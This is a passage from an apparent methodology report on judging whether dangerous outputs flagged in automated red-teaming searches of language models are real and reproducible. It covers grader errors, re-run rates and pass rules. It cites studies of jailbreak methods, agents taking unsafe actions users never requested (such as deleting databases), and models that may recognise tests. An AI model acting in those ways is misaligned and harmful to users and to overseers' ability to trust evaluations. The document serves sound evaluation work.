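If the numbers were reversed, with 30 dangerous outputs and 10 harmless ones scoring 10, three-quarters of the top 20 would be dangerous. People hope for this when they sort by score, and with a good grader they may well get it. But Yano and colleagues' reward models often scored wrong answers more variably than right ones, which fills the top of a list with mistakes. An evaluator can find out which case applies with little effort by reading the top 20 and a random sample of all the flagged outputs, then comparing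 the two.

### Steering the search by the grader's score

Many searches use the results of one round to plan the next, varying the prompts that scored highest and drawing more outputs from them. This is an efficient way to find dangerous outputs if the scores are accurate. But if the grader consistently scores some kind of output too high, the search will also collect more and more outputs of that kind.

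To see how fast this can happen, suppose that the worked search's 100 false flags all come from five decoys, which are harmless prompts whose outputs the grader wrongly flags 20% of the time. The grader never flags outputs from the other 975 harmless prompts, or harmless outputs from the dangerous prompts. The first round still produces 100 true flags and 100 false ones. The evaluator then makes another 100,000 draws, dividing them among the prompts in proportion to the flags each has received.

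| Round | Draws on dangerous prompts | Draws on decoys | True flags | False flags | Precision per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20% |
| 3 | 20,000 | 80,000 | 1,000 | 16,000 | 6% |

(The remaining draws in the first round go to the other harmless prompts.) The grader flags a decoy's outputs four times as often as a dangerous prompt's, so each round divides the odds that a flag is real by four. The grader's false positive rate over the whole search also rises, from 0.1% to about 10% and then 16%, though the grader has not changed. Using the first-round rate to predict precision in the third round would therefore give a badly wrong answer.

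Steering favours whatever the grader flags most often. If the dangerous prompts had a true rate of 50%, they would be flagged more often than the decoys, and precision would rise with each round. But a well-trained model seldom does the dangerous thing on half of its attempts. A search that rewrites its prompts can also create new decoys, because any change that makes harmless text look worse to the grader raises the score and is kept for the next round.

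### What people found when they labelled flagged outputs

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of graders on this kind of material in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They applied several methods of getting past safeguards to four open-weight models, kept outputs that the StrongREJECT grader flagged, and collected 6,642 human-verified labels. They then tested four other graders against those labels.

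The paper's counts of harmful and harmless labels don't match its percentages, and the summary in the listing for ICML, a machine learning conference, repeats only the total. StrongREJECT had already flagged these outputs, so the share labeled harmful would be its per-output precision on this material. That precision remains uncertain because of the mismatch.

The main comparison avoids the problem by using 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful for every pairing of model and method. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The graders did little better, and sometimes worse. One grader's accuracy on answers to undisguised requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

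A poorly placed threshold can make a good grader look bad, so Schwinn and colleagues also measured how often a harmful output scored above a harmless one. Chance is again 50%. For one grader judging one model's outputs, the figure ranged from 48% to 64% depending on the method, so no threshold would have made it reliable. A grader at chance flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so s equals f in Bayes' rule and precision is no higher than the base rate.

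Agreement among graders was also poor evidence. On several of the 100 kinds of harmful request, the graders were nearly unanimous but consistently disagreed with the human labels. Three of the graders were right 54%, 59% and 51% of the time overall, but only 17%, 30% and 23% of the time on outputs that all the other graders had got wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the two sets of figures would have been about the same. The graders' average scores also had no clear relationship with human ratings.

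Studies of safeguards commonly make these errors worse by using the one-flag rule, which counts a method as successful on a request if the grader flagged any of its outputs. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the success rates by multiplying each by the grader's precision for that method. In one comparison, the method that had looked best, which relies on drawing a very large number of outputs, came out worst after the correction. In a hypothetical case, a method with a 90% success rate and 30% precision would fall to 27%, below a method with a 50% success rate and 80% precision, which would fall to 40%.

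This correction is better than none, but the precision has to be measured per output if the success rate counts outputs, and per prompt if it counts prompts. In the worked search, the grader flags 113 prompts after 100 draws each. Multiplying by the precision per output (50%) gives an estimate of 57 dangerous prompts, when there are only 20. Multiplying by the precision per prompt (18%) gives 20. To correct a count of prompts, an evaluator should therefore have people check a random sample of flagged prompts, because a random sample of flagged outputs will over-represent the prompts with many flags.

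Schwinn and colleagues also used the human labels to estimate the chance that at least one of several flagged outputs is truly harmful. For the method that relies on heavy sampling, one flag gave very little confidence, and they recommend collecting several flags per request before declaring success. If each flag had an independent 20% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of N was right would be 1 − 0.8ᴺ, or 67% for five flags and 89% for ten. But flags on the same request are rarely independent. A decoy could collect ten flags that are all wrong, so the human labels are a better guide than the formula.

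The study's evidence on steering is weaker. Human ratings of harm stayed roughly flat as the methods refined their prompts, and Schwinn and colleagues suspect that the refinement was optimizing for quirks of the grader. But the graders' scores didn't rise consistently either, though they should have if the methods were getting better at exploiting those quirks. The study also kept only flagged outputs, which probably removed most refusals from the early rounds. If refinement mainly turns refusals into harmful answers, that filter would hide its effect.

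The same filter limits how far the headline result generalizes. The study kept only outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most of the easy harmless cases, such as plain refusals. One grader had already misjudged the harmless outputs that remained. Suppose a search yields 1,000 outputs. Nine hundred are refusals that any grader gets right, and a first grader flags the other 100, half of them correctly. If a second grader is right on 55 of those 100, its accuracy is 55% on the flagged outputs and 95.5% on the whole set. Near-chance accuracy on flagged outputs is therefore weak evidence of how graders perform on ordinary ones.

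*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) shows how much a grader's agreement with a human can depend on which outputs are checked. One person checked a grader that had judged every response five times. They agreed on 79% of the responses where the grader's five verdicts were unanimous, but no more often than chance where the verdicts were split. In a sample weighted towards hard cases, the person also confirmed 85% of the responses that the grader called breaches of the safeguards and found many breaches it had missed, so graders of adversarial outputs don't always flag too much.

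The four models that Schwinn and colleagues tested were also small (1 to 32 billion parameters), and the larger models' outputs were slightly easier to judge. Their result applies most directly to a team that has a second grader check the first grader's flags, because the second grader receives only the 100 hard outputs and none of the 900 easy ones.

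## How often flagged outputs reproduce in practice

In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search and then re-ran what it found, so their results measure the drop directly. They studied computer-use agents, AI models that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their software slightly rewords a harmless request, lets the agent attempt it, and has a grader look for unsafe actions the user didn't ask for. If the grader finds none, the software rewords the request again, up to ten times.

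Researchers took 152 prompts that had each led Claude 4.5 Haiku to do something harmful on their only run during the search, and ran each one five more times. The agent did something harmful in 57.6% of the re-runs, down from 100% in the search, and 87.5% of the prompts led to harm at least once in the five re-runs.

The prompts evidently differed a good deal in how often they caused harm. If all of them had a true rate of 57.6%, only about 2 of the 152 would have caused no harm in five re-runs, but 19 did not. The other 133 caused harm in an average of 3.3 of their five re-runs. Jones and colleagues call a prompt reproducible if it causes harm at least once in five re-runs. A prompt with a true rate of only 20% would pass that test two times in three, so the 58% average rate of harm is more informative than the 87.5% of prompts that passed.

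Some of the original finds were grader errors. Three people reviewed 166 flagged runs and upheld 79.5% of them by majority vote (76.8% of the 69 from Haiku). This figure is precision per output, although the paper calls it a true positive rate. Reviewers upheld 89% of the flags that the grader had rated high or critical and 69% of those it had rated low or minimal, so sorting by severity helped separate real finds from errors here.

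An AI grader also judged the re-runs, so a harmless prompt that the grader reliably misjudges would look reproducible. If 77% of the 152 finds were real, the real ones repeated about 75% of the time assuming the mistaken ones were never flagged again, or 58% assuming the mistaken ones were flagged again as often as the real ones. The 152 prompts also came from only eight tasks, and Claude 4.5 Haiku was a small model from 2025, so the results may not carry over to a large 2026 model.

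### Successes that a program can check

When a program can check whether an agent succeeded, no AI grader is needed, and any drop on a re-run comes from luck in the agent's attempts. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to trigger 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, then tried all 100 again under identical settings. It succeeded on 56 the first time and 52 the second. The 52 included 45 of the original 56 (80%) and 7 of the 44 it had failed to trigger before. Someone who re-ran only the successes would have seen the success rate fall from 100% to 80%, even though the agent's overall rate fell only from 56% to 52%.

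*MobileCybench* (2026), a test of finding weaknesses in mobile apps, gives a similar figure. In one set of paired attempts, both attempts succeeded in 25 pairs and only one succeeded in 11, so for any given success, there was an 82% chance that the other attempt also succeeded. The agents hit the same weakness in 42 of the 44 repeats that could be compared, but they wrote quite different code each time, so an evaluator who expected the same text would have missed most of these reproductions.

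Reliability also varies between models. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reports 400 runs against one target, in which the least reliable model succeeded fully in 25% of its runs and the most reliable in 85%.

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt publicly reported incidents in which AI agents had caused harm, such as deleting a company's database. They ran the reconstructions offline and used code to determine whether harm occurred. For 15 of the reconstructions, they did a few initial runs and then 30 or 60 more on GPT-5.6-luna, a 2026 model from OpenAI.

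| Harmful runs at first | Situations | Harmful runs when repeated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 7 | 196 of 210 (93%) |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| 1 of 3 | 1 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| None | 5 | 0 of 210 |

The ten situations that caused any harm at first did so in 87% of their initial runs and 85% of the repeats. Harm fell from 3 of 3 runs to 20 of 30 in one situation and rose from 1 of 3 to 12 of 30 in another. Wang and colleagues had not picked these cases from thousands for their high scores, and most of the true rates were close to 0% or 100%, so chance could have little effect on the results. Across all 108 of their rebuilt situations and five models, differences between situations explained 75% of the variance in how often harm occurred, and differences between models explained 2%.

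The researchers also replayed 208 harmful runs from just before the first harmful step, letting the same model choose that step again. They classed only 14 as rare slips, meaning harm occurred in fewer than three of five replays and in none of three more. Harm should reproduce more often in these replays than in runs started from scratch, because the replays keep the steps that came before it.

### Requests that no search selected

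Larsen (2026, *The Instability of Safety*) gave 876 harmful requests from two standard collections to four open-weight models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, using four temperatures and five random seeds (starting numbers for the software's random choices). An AI grader labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests had answers with different labels.

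That is a low bar, since 19 refusals and one hedged answer count as a change. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, or 11.4% if partial help counts as refusal. Some of the changes came from the grader. For the two models that a second grader also judged, the share fell from 26.8% to 17.5% when Larsen kept only the answers on which both graders agreed, though that filter may also remove some real variation.

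Stability varied by type of request, and the least stable requests were not the most dangerous ones. In a closer analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright requests had fewer than 16 of 20 answers with the same label, but none of the 15 self-harm requests did. The overall figure is therefore not a reliable guide for an evaluator worried about weapons or cyberattacks.

The study measures instability, not the drop after selection, because no search had selected these requests for a high score. Its results for the 454 combinations of request and model with at least one compliant answer come closer to measuring that drop. In the median combination, the model complied about half the time, and in 69% of combinations it complied at least one time in five. But Larsen used the same 20 answers to pick the combinations and to measure their rates, so the rates are probably somewhat too high.

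Larsen found that a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label 92.5% of the time. This is little reassurance when looking for rare dangerous behaviour, because if a prompt yields a dangerous output 5% of the time, the majority label will almost always be harmless.

### Different answers at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% of the requests in Larsen's study changed label across the five seeds. All five answers were identical to the last character on 73.4% of requests for Llama 3.1 8B, but on only 17.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

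Larsen attributes the differences to arithmetic on graphics processors, the chips that run the models, but did not test this explanation. These chips round their results, so a sum can depend slightly on the order in which they add the numbers. That order can change with the other requests they are processing at the time. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely.

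The grader also caused some of the label changes. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to 154 requests, but the grader gave mixed labels on 9 of them, or 5.8%. If it did so at the same rate across all 876 requests, the grader alone would have produced about 51 of the 81 label changes for that model at temperature zero. Llama gave five identical answers to 643 requests, and the grader gave mixed labels on only 1. The grader ran at a temperature of 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

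Commercial models also give varying answers at temperature zero. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 ordinary prompts, such as arithmetic questions and requests for short programs, ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A single re-run at temperature zero therefore can't settle whether a finding is real. The figures don't measure how often a safety verdict would change, because the prompts were harmless and answers with different wording often mean the same thing.

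### Ten harmful verdicts in a row

In their main experiment, Monteuuis and colleagues tested four methods of getting past safeguards on five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with two versions of the classifier Llama Guard as graders. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row to count a success, instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The paper opens with the complaint that a prompt that works once may fail on later attempts, so a reader could easily mistake the drop for a measure of how often that happens.

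The paper's repeated-verdict test almost certainly measures grader noise. The paper describes the procedure both as grading a fixed answer repeatedly and, in places, as drawing new answers, but the results support the first description. With the grader at temperature zero, requiring ten verdicts gave exactly the same success rate as requiring one, in every configuration. If the model had written new answers each time, some would surely have been harmless, and the rate would have fallen even with a perfectly consistent grader.

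A little grading noise is enough to produce such a drop. If a grader calls an answer harmful 95% of the time, the chance of ten harmful verdicts in a row is only 60%. At 90%, the chance is 35%. When the search kept only prompts that had received ten harmful verdicts, most of the later drop disappeared, as one would expect if borderline cases had caused it.

The paper contradicts itself on the effect of the grader's temperature. According to its introduction, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 inflates the success rate from a single verdict by up to 54 points. According to the results section, the same change lowers success by 15 to 54 points, with one example falling from 86% to 32% when the test required ten verdicts. The second account makes more sense, because a more erratic grader is less likely to give the same verdict ten times. The introduction seems to have the direction wrong and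 to apply a ten-verdict result to a single verdict.

The size of the experiment is also unclear. The results section mentions ten prompts, but the appendix gives confidence intervals for 1,000 prompts with five seeds each. At a success rate of 80%, those 5,000 cases would give a margin of error of about 1 percentage point either way. Ten prompts with five seeds each would give about 11 points, and more in practice because runs of the same prompt resemble each other. The drop is believable, but its exact size shouldn't be given much weight.

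The word "confirmed" can cause similar confusion. *AdversaBench* (2026) counts a failure as confirmed when a panel of AI graders agrees on it, with the help of a further grader if necessary. All 45 starting prompts produced a confirmed failure. This agreement is evidence about the stored text, and does not show how often the prompt would produce such text again.

### One hundred answers to each request

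In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an older open-weight model, and collected 100 new answers to each at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, their three graders had found no successes. With 100, at least one answer was graded a success for 100% of requests by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model with written scoring instructions.

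Manual inspection counted about 42% of the requests (21 of 50) as successes. Some of the answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. If the manual figure is right, precision per prompt was at most 42% for the phrase check (21 of 50), 53% for the classifier (21 of 40) and 84% for the language model (21 of 25). The inspection was informal, and one author used personal judgement to decide what counted as success.

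In a separate test in the same paper, a scoring model picked the top one of several answers to each request for evaluation. In 31 of 50 cases for one model, the top answer merely restated the request.

Each of these percentages counts requests that produced a dangerous output at least once, so none is a reproduction rate. If every request had a true rate of just 0.7%, about half would yield a dangerous output within 100 answers. A single re-run of any of those requests would still be harmless more than 99% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers unlikely without ruling them out. The manual count gives this some support, though they leave open how much of the increase comes from incoherent answers that fooled the graders.

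### Why a real behaviour may not return

A run of harmless outputs can follow a genuine finding for several reasons, and the records often help to tell them apart.

| Cause | What the evaluator is likely to see |
|---|---|
| Low true rate | The behaviour returns occasionally, with nothing else changed |
| Different model version | The old version still does it, and results on many other prompts shift at the same time |
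| New safeguard outside the model | Empty or standard replies, or notices that a filter blocked the request |
| Missing context or tools | The run departs from the original before the dangerous step, or reaches its limit on turns |
| Numerical differences between servers | Answers at temperature zero match up to some word and then diverge |
| The model recognises the test | Its reasoning mentions a test, or the behaviour returns in a more realistic scenario |
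| Service failure | Timeouts, error messages and fewer finished runs |

Many prompts produce harmful answers only rarely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that drawing 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests raised the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model. If a prompt's true rate is one in a thousand, there is about a 90% chance that 100 re-runs will all be harmless. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) concludes that a moderate number of samples finds most of the harmful behaviour observable in practice. The two results are compatible, because a few samples are enough to find the prompts with high rates, but finding the rest takes thousands.

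Whether a finding reproduces depends heavily on the model version. None of the five current models that Wang and colleagues tested caused harm in 51 of the 108 rebuilt situations. Older or weaker models then caused the reported harm in 23 of those 51 with no change to the set-up, so the original reports probably described real behaviour that newer models no longer show. Jones and colleagues tried 117 human-verified prompts from two Claude models on other agents. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something unsafe in at least one of three runs on 41% of the prompts, and OpenAI's Operator did so on 49%. Re-running a finding on a related model is therefore a poor substitute for using the original version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

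A safety filter can make a model look safer than it is. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's filter returned empty replies in 30 situations. They excluded these, along with situations affected by a separate set-up error, and found harm in 12% of runs on the remaining 63. Counting the empty replies as harmless would have lowered the figure to about 8%. The lower figure might be a fair estimate for customers who use the model behind the filter, but it would be a poor measure of the model itself.

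Missing context is harder to spot, because the evaluator may not know what is missing. Three of Wang and colleagues' situations reproduced once the agent had more turns. Another eight reproduced after the researchers restored a detail of the product, such as how it displayed the agent's replies. Twelve never reproduced, and in seven of those, the public report described the harmful command but little of the session that led to it. An evaluator who has saved the full transcript, tool outputs and settings should do much better than someone working from a news story.

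The software around the model made little difference in one comparison. Wang and colleagues ran ten situations in two commercial coding products and in their own simpler set-up. One model caused harm in 3 of 30 runs with both kinds of software. The other caused harm in 3 of 30 runs with one kind and 4 of 30 with the other.

If a flagged output doesn't reproduce, the model may have recognised that it was being tested, but this is a weaker explanation when the evaluator re-runs exactly the same prompt, since any clues were there the first time. It could still apply if the model notices the clues only on some runs, or if the evaluator rebuilt the scenario and made it less convincing. Wang and colleagues checked a related possibility, that models remember the incidents from the news. Given the opening of each situation, three models named the right incident in only 12 of 108 cases, and harm occurred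 about as often in those cases as in the rest. However, a model could suspect an evaluation without recognising the incident.

Service failures are the easiest cause to rule out. In the 400-run study, the software did not retry when Claude's servers were overloaded, which made Claude look less capable than it was. Wang and colleagues calculated their rates from the 6,439 runs that finished, excluding 39 that ended in errors.

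## Re-running a flagged prompt

Re-running a flagged prompt once seldom settles whether it is dangerous. In the worked search, the grader flagged 113 prompts after 100 draws each, and 20 of them were dangerous. A dangerous prompt gets another flag on about 5% of new runs and a harmless one on 0.1%. If the evaluator re-ran all 113 prompts once, they should expect about one flag, a rate of about 1%, although 18% of the prompts are dangerous.

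A clean re-run lowers the chance that a prompt is dangerous from 18% to 17%. A second flag raises it to about 92% if the grader's mistakes are random, but only one of the 20 dangerous prompts is likely to be flagged again. An evaluator who dropped every prompt that came back clean would discard the other 19.

A confirmation run avoids this by drawing many fresh samples under rules the evaluator sets beforehand. There is little official guidance on how to do one. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) that consistent practices for reproducible AI evaluations were only starting to appear. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, doesn't cover adversarial testing or the interpretation of results. Geneticists and drug researchers have more experience with the problem,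 since they routinely pick a few candidates out of a million and test them again.

### The steps in order

1. List every candidate from the search, and record how many prompts and outputs the search covered.
2. Freeze the prompt, context, tools, model version, sampling settings, grader and threshold.
3. Write down how many runs each candidate will get and how many flags it needs to pass.
4. Draw all the fresh samples for every candidate.
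5. Apply the pass rule to the fresh samples only, and report the result for every candidate, including those that failed.

The record should include the size of the search, because it determines how many false candidates to expect. If three prompts are flagged out of 10,000, all three could easily be grader errors, whereas three out of ten would be alarming. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend recording how the evaluator selected candidates and which version of the grader scored them.

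Small changes in settings can substantially change a test's results. For *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) repeated one safety test of Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable settings. They varied the chat template (the hidden text that marks where each speaker's turn begins), the model's numerical precision and the filtering of unusual characters. The share of requests that got past the model's safeguards ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they removed the system prompt. An evaluator who changed one of these settings between the search and the confirmation run couldn't tell whether a lower rate came from luck or from the change.

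Drug researchers have had the same problem. In *Identification of Small Molecule Inhibitors of Clostridium perfringens ε-Toxin Cytotoxicity*, only 158 of 915 promising compounds (17%) worked when retested, which the researchers attributed partly to using a higher dose of toxin in the second test. Rockefeller University's *From Screening Hit to Evidence* advises retesting under the original conditions, with a fresh sample of the compound where possible. For a language model, this means generating new outputs at the temperature used in the search, even if customers use a different one. A claim about what customers will see needs a separate run at their settings.

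When a company hosts the model, an outsider can't keep every condition fixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on prompt security, therefore treats such results as measurements from a particular date rather than permanent facts about the model. Its software logs the prompt, response, grader decision, settings and time of each run. It helps to start the confirmation run soon after the search and to include some prompts that the grader didn't flag. If the grader starts flagging those too, the model or the grader has probably changed.

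### Choosing the pass rule

Suppose each of the 113 candidates gets 300 fresh runs. With a false positive rate of one in a thousand, a harmless prompt collects 0.3 false flags on average, so quite a few harmless prompts will get at least one. The chance that a harmless prompt gets k or more flags in n runs is

P(k or more) = Σ C(n, j) fʲ (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where f is the false positive rate and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The evaluator doesn't know which candidates are harmless, so the cautious approach is to calculate as if all 113 were.

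| Flags needed in 300 runs | False confirmations expected | Chance of at least one | Chance of confirming a prompt with a 0.5% true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 | nearly 100% | 84% |
| 2 | 4.2 | 99% | 54% |
| 3 | 0.4 | 33% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 3% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 4% |

Requiring four flags to confirm a prompt is sensible here. It keeps the chance of any false confirmation near 3%, and a prompt with a 5% true rate almost always reaches four, since it gets about 15 flags on average. But the rule confirms only about one in nine prompts with a true rate of 0.5%. Requiring only two flags would confirm half of those, but it would also confirm about four harmless prompts.

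Running each candidate more times solves this. With 2,000 runs per candidate, a harmless prompt gets two false flags on average, and requiring nine flags to confirm a candidate keeps the chance of any false confirmation just under 3%.

| True rate of the prompt | Confirmed by 4 flags in 300 runs | Confirmed by 9 flags in 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 2% | 88% | nearly 100% |
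| 1% | 42% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2% |

This takes 226,000 runs, more than twice as many as the search. The smaller version takes 33,900. Even with the larger number, a prompt whose true rate is no higher than the grader's false positive rate will nearly always fail. The evaluator should therefore decide at the start what rate would matter and choose the number of runs based on that rate.

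The rate from the search is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs, because luck has already inflated it. Suppose a prompt got three real hits in its 100 search draws, although its true rate is 1%. If the rate were 3%, 99 runs would have a 95% chance of showing the behaviour again. At 1%, the chance is only 63%. *The projack*, a paper on correcting this bias in genetics, warns that inflated first estimates lead researchers to plan follow-up studies that are too small and then wrongly declare that a real effect failed to replicate. It illustrates the bias with ten genetic markers for psoriasis that were among the most significant of 480,000. All ten had weaker effects in a larger second sample, although the marker with the strongest effect weakened comparatively little.

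The pass rule also depends heavily on f, the grader's false positive rate. If the actual rate on this kind of text were 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the four-flag rule would let in 1.5 harmless prompts on average instead of 0.03. Beyer and colleagues recommend that researchers who make many attempts per request allow for the grader's false positives and, where possible, have people check the outputs. Passing shows only that the grader flags a prompt's outputs more often than random mistakes would explain. A harmless prompt would also pass if the grader made the same mistake on every run.

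The measured rate of a prompt that passes also tends to be too high. Passing requires at least four flags in 300 runs, a rate of 1.3%, so a prompt with a true rate of 0.5% that passes will appear at least two and a half times as dangerous as it is. The bias is negligible for a prompt with a true rate of 5%, because nearly all such prompts pass. Reporting the counts for every candidate lets readers see which case applies.

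### When no run gets a flag

If the true rate of harmful outputs is p, the chance of n harmless runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for any n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The upper limit is about 1% after 300 harmless runs and, by the exact formula, about 14% after 20.

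The same equation gives the number of runs needed to see a behaviour at least once with 95% probability.

| True rate | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Both calculations assume that the grader catches every dangerous output. If it catches only half, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% after 300 clean runs. Passing requires more than seeing the behaviour once, because about a quarter of harmless prompts get at least one flag in 300 runs.

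A published limit can differ from 3/n because it comes from a two-sided interval. For example, *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 attempts against two models and gives a 95% upper limit of 2.60%, whereas 3/140 is 2.1%. The two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% for error at the top end, so its upper limit is about 3.7/n. Either limit is fine if the evaluator says which one they used. More importantly, those 140 attempts covered a mixture of models and tasks, so the limit applies to the average over the mixture, and one task could have a much higher rate.

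The upper limit also needs to be higher when there are many candidates. If all 113 candidates had 300 clean runs, each would have an upper limit of 1%, but a few of those limits could be wrong. For 95% confidence that all 113 limits hold, each would have to be about 2.5%.

### Two-stage and sequential designs

A fixed design gives every candidate the same number of runs, even the hopeless ones. A two-stage design gives every candidate a few runs first, drops those with no flags, and uses the remaining runs on the others. *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) describes the genetic version as a separate test for each marker that can stop early for futility.

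In the worked search, a first stage of 100 fresh runs per prompt would drop about 84 of the 93 harmless prompts and almost none of the 20 dangerous ones. Giving the remaining 29 or so prompts another 2,000 runs each, and applying the nine-flag rule only to those later runs, would bring the total to about 69,000 runs instead of 226,000. But this would miss more of the rare behaviours that the 2,000 runs were meant to find. A prompt with a 0.5% true rate has only a 45% chance of passing the first stage, so its overall chance of confirmation falls from 85% to 38%.

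A sequential design lets the evaluator check the results after every run and stop as soon as they are clear. It needs its own pass rule, because repeated checks give a harmless prompt more chances to appear dangerous. One method keeps a running score for each candidate, starting at 1. Each flag multiplies the score by 51, because a flag is about 51 times as likely from a prompt with a 5% true rate as from a harmless one. Each clean run multiplies it by 0.95, because a clean run is slightly less likely from a dangerous prompt than from a harmless one.

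The chance that a harmless prompt's score ever reaches L is at most 1/L, however often the evaluator checks it. To keep the chance of any false confirmation among 113 candidates to at most 5%, L has to be 113/0.05, or 2,260. Three flags in the first 80 or so runs are enough to reach that score, and each further flag offsets about 77 more clean runs. The evaluator can also drop a candidate when its score falls below 1/100, which takes 90 runs if there are no flags. A prompt with a true rate of 5% has at most a 1% chance of being dropped this way.

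On average, this method needs about 63 runs to confirm one of the dangerous prompts and 98 to drop a harmless one. The whole list takes roughly 10,000 runs, less than a third of the 33,900 in the fixed design. But like the two-stage design, this method will usually drop prompts with much lower rates than it was set up to find.

Other sequential methods don't need a target rate. They use a confidence sequence, which *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains as a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so the evaluator can stop at any point. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to repeated outputs from a single prompt. After n runs, its interval extends on either side of the observed rate by

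rₙ = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / 2n )

where δ is the permitted chance of error. The evaluator stops when the whole interval lies on one side of the limit that matters.

This formula is a poor choice for rare behaviour because it allows for as much random variation as a coin toss. At 300 runs and δ = 5%, it gives a margin of about 10 percentage points either way. Even with no flags, the evaluator would need about 32,000 runs to show that the rate was below 1%, compared with 299 in a fixed design. (The formula also seems slightly too narrow for its intended guarantee, because the chances of error it allows at 1, 2, 4 and 8 runs are δ, δ/2, δ/3 and δ/4, and the sum of such a series grows without limit.) The method in *CELEUS* (2026) produces narrower intervals when results vary less, so it suits rare behaviour.

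*CITE* (2026) gives some idea of what a test loses by being allowed to stop early. It tests whether a given answer is the one a model gives most often, which is a different problem with the same statistical structure. In an easy simulated case with at most 64 samples, the sequential method reached a verdict 89% of the time, compared with 93% for a fixed design, but needed only about 36 samples on average. That seems a good trade when runs are expensive, as they are for agents that work for an hour at a time. For short replies from a cheap model, a fixed design is easier to explain and to get right.

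### How strict to be with a long list

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of error by the number of candidates. With 113 candidates and a 5% limit, each candidate's chance of false confirmation can be at most 0.05/113, or 0.044%. Requiring four flags in 300 runs meets this limit, since the chance is 0.026%, but requiring only three raises it to 0.36%.

False-discovery-rate control instead limits the average share of confirmed candidates that are false. The usual procedure calculates a p-value for each candidate, which is the chance that a harmless prompt would get at least as many flags. It then sorts the candidates from smallest p-value to largest and finds the last one whose p-value is at most its position × q/m, where m is the number of candidates and q is the permitted share. That candidate and all those before it pass. With about 20 candidates passing and q at 5%,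 the cutoff is 20 × 0.05/113, or 0.9%, so three flags are now enough. The chance of confirming a prompt with a 0.5% true rate rises from 11% to 27%, and the list gains a false entry about one time in three.

The choice between controlling the false discovery rate and using Bonferroni depends on how the results will be used. A team compiling a list of prompts for developers to fix can tolerate one false positive in twenty, and drug researchers often take this approach. For example, *Discovery of repurposing drug candidates for the treatment of diseases* set its false discovery rate at 1%. If a single confirmed prompt could trigger a penalty or halt a release, the chance of even one false positive matters more than the average quality of the list, so Bonferroni is the better choice.

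In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations* (2007), a working group of the US National Cancer Institute and National Human Genome Research Institute noted that the Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when neighbouring genetic markers carry much the same information. The same problem arises with fifty rewordings of one prompt. The group saw merit in a less strict threshold for candidates with a strong prior case, provided that researchers declare it before the analysis begins. Declaring it early matters because researchers can easily find a good reason for an exception once they have seen the results.

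### Should the discovery sample count?

Leaving out the discovery sample means not using 100 draws per prompt, but counting them would bias the result towards confirmation, because every candidate is on the list for getting at least one flag in those draws. If the evaluator kept the four-flag rule and counted the search's flags towards it, the chance of at least one false confirmation among the 113 candidates would rise from 3% to about 47%.

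Geneticists have a serious argument for including the data from the original search anyway. *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis* (2006) showed that combining both stages almost always detects more real associations than testing the second stage alone, even though it requires a stricter threshold. That threshold has to correct for everything tested in the original search, not only the candidates that survived. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* corrected for all 3,205 genes.

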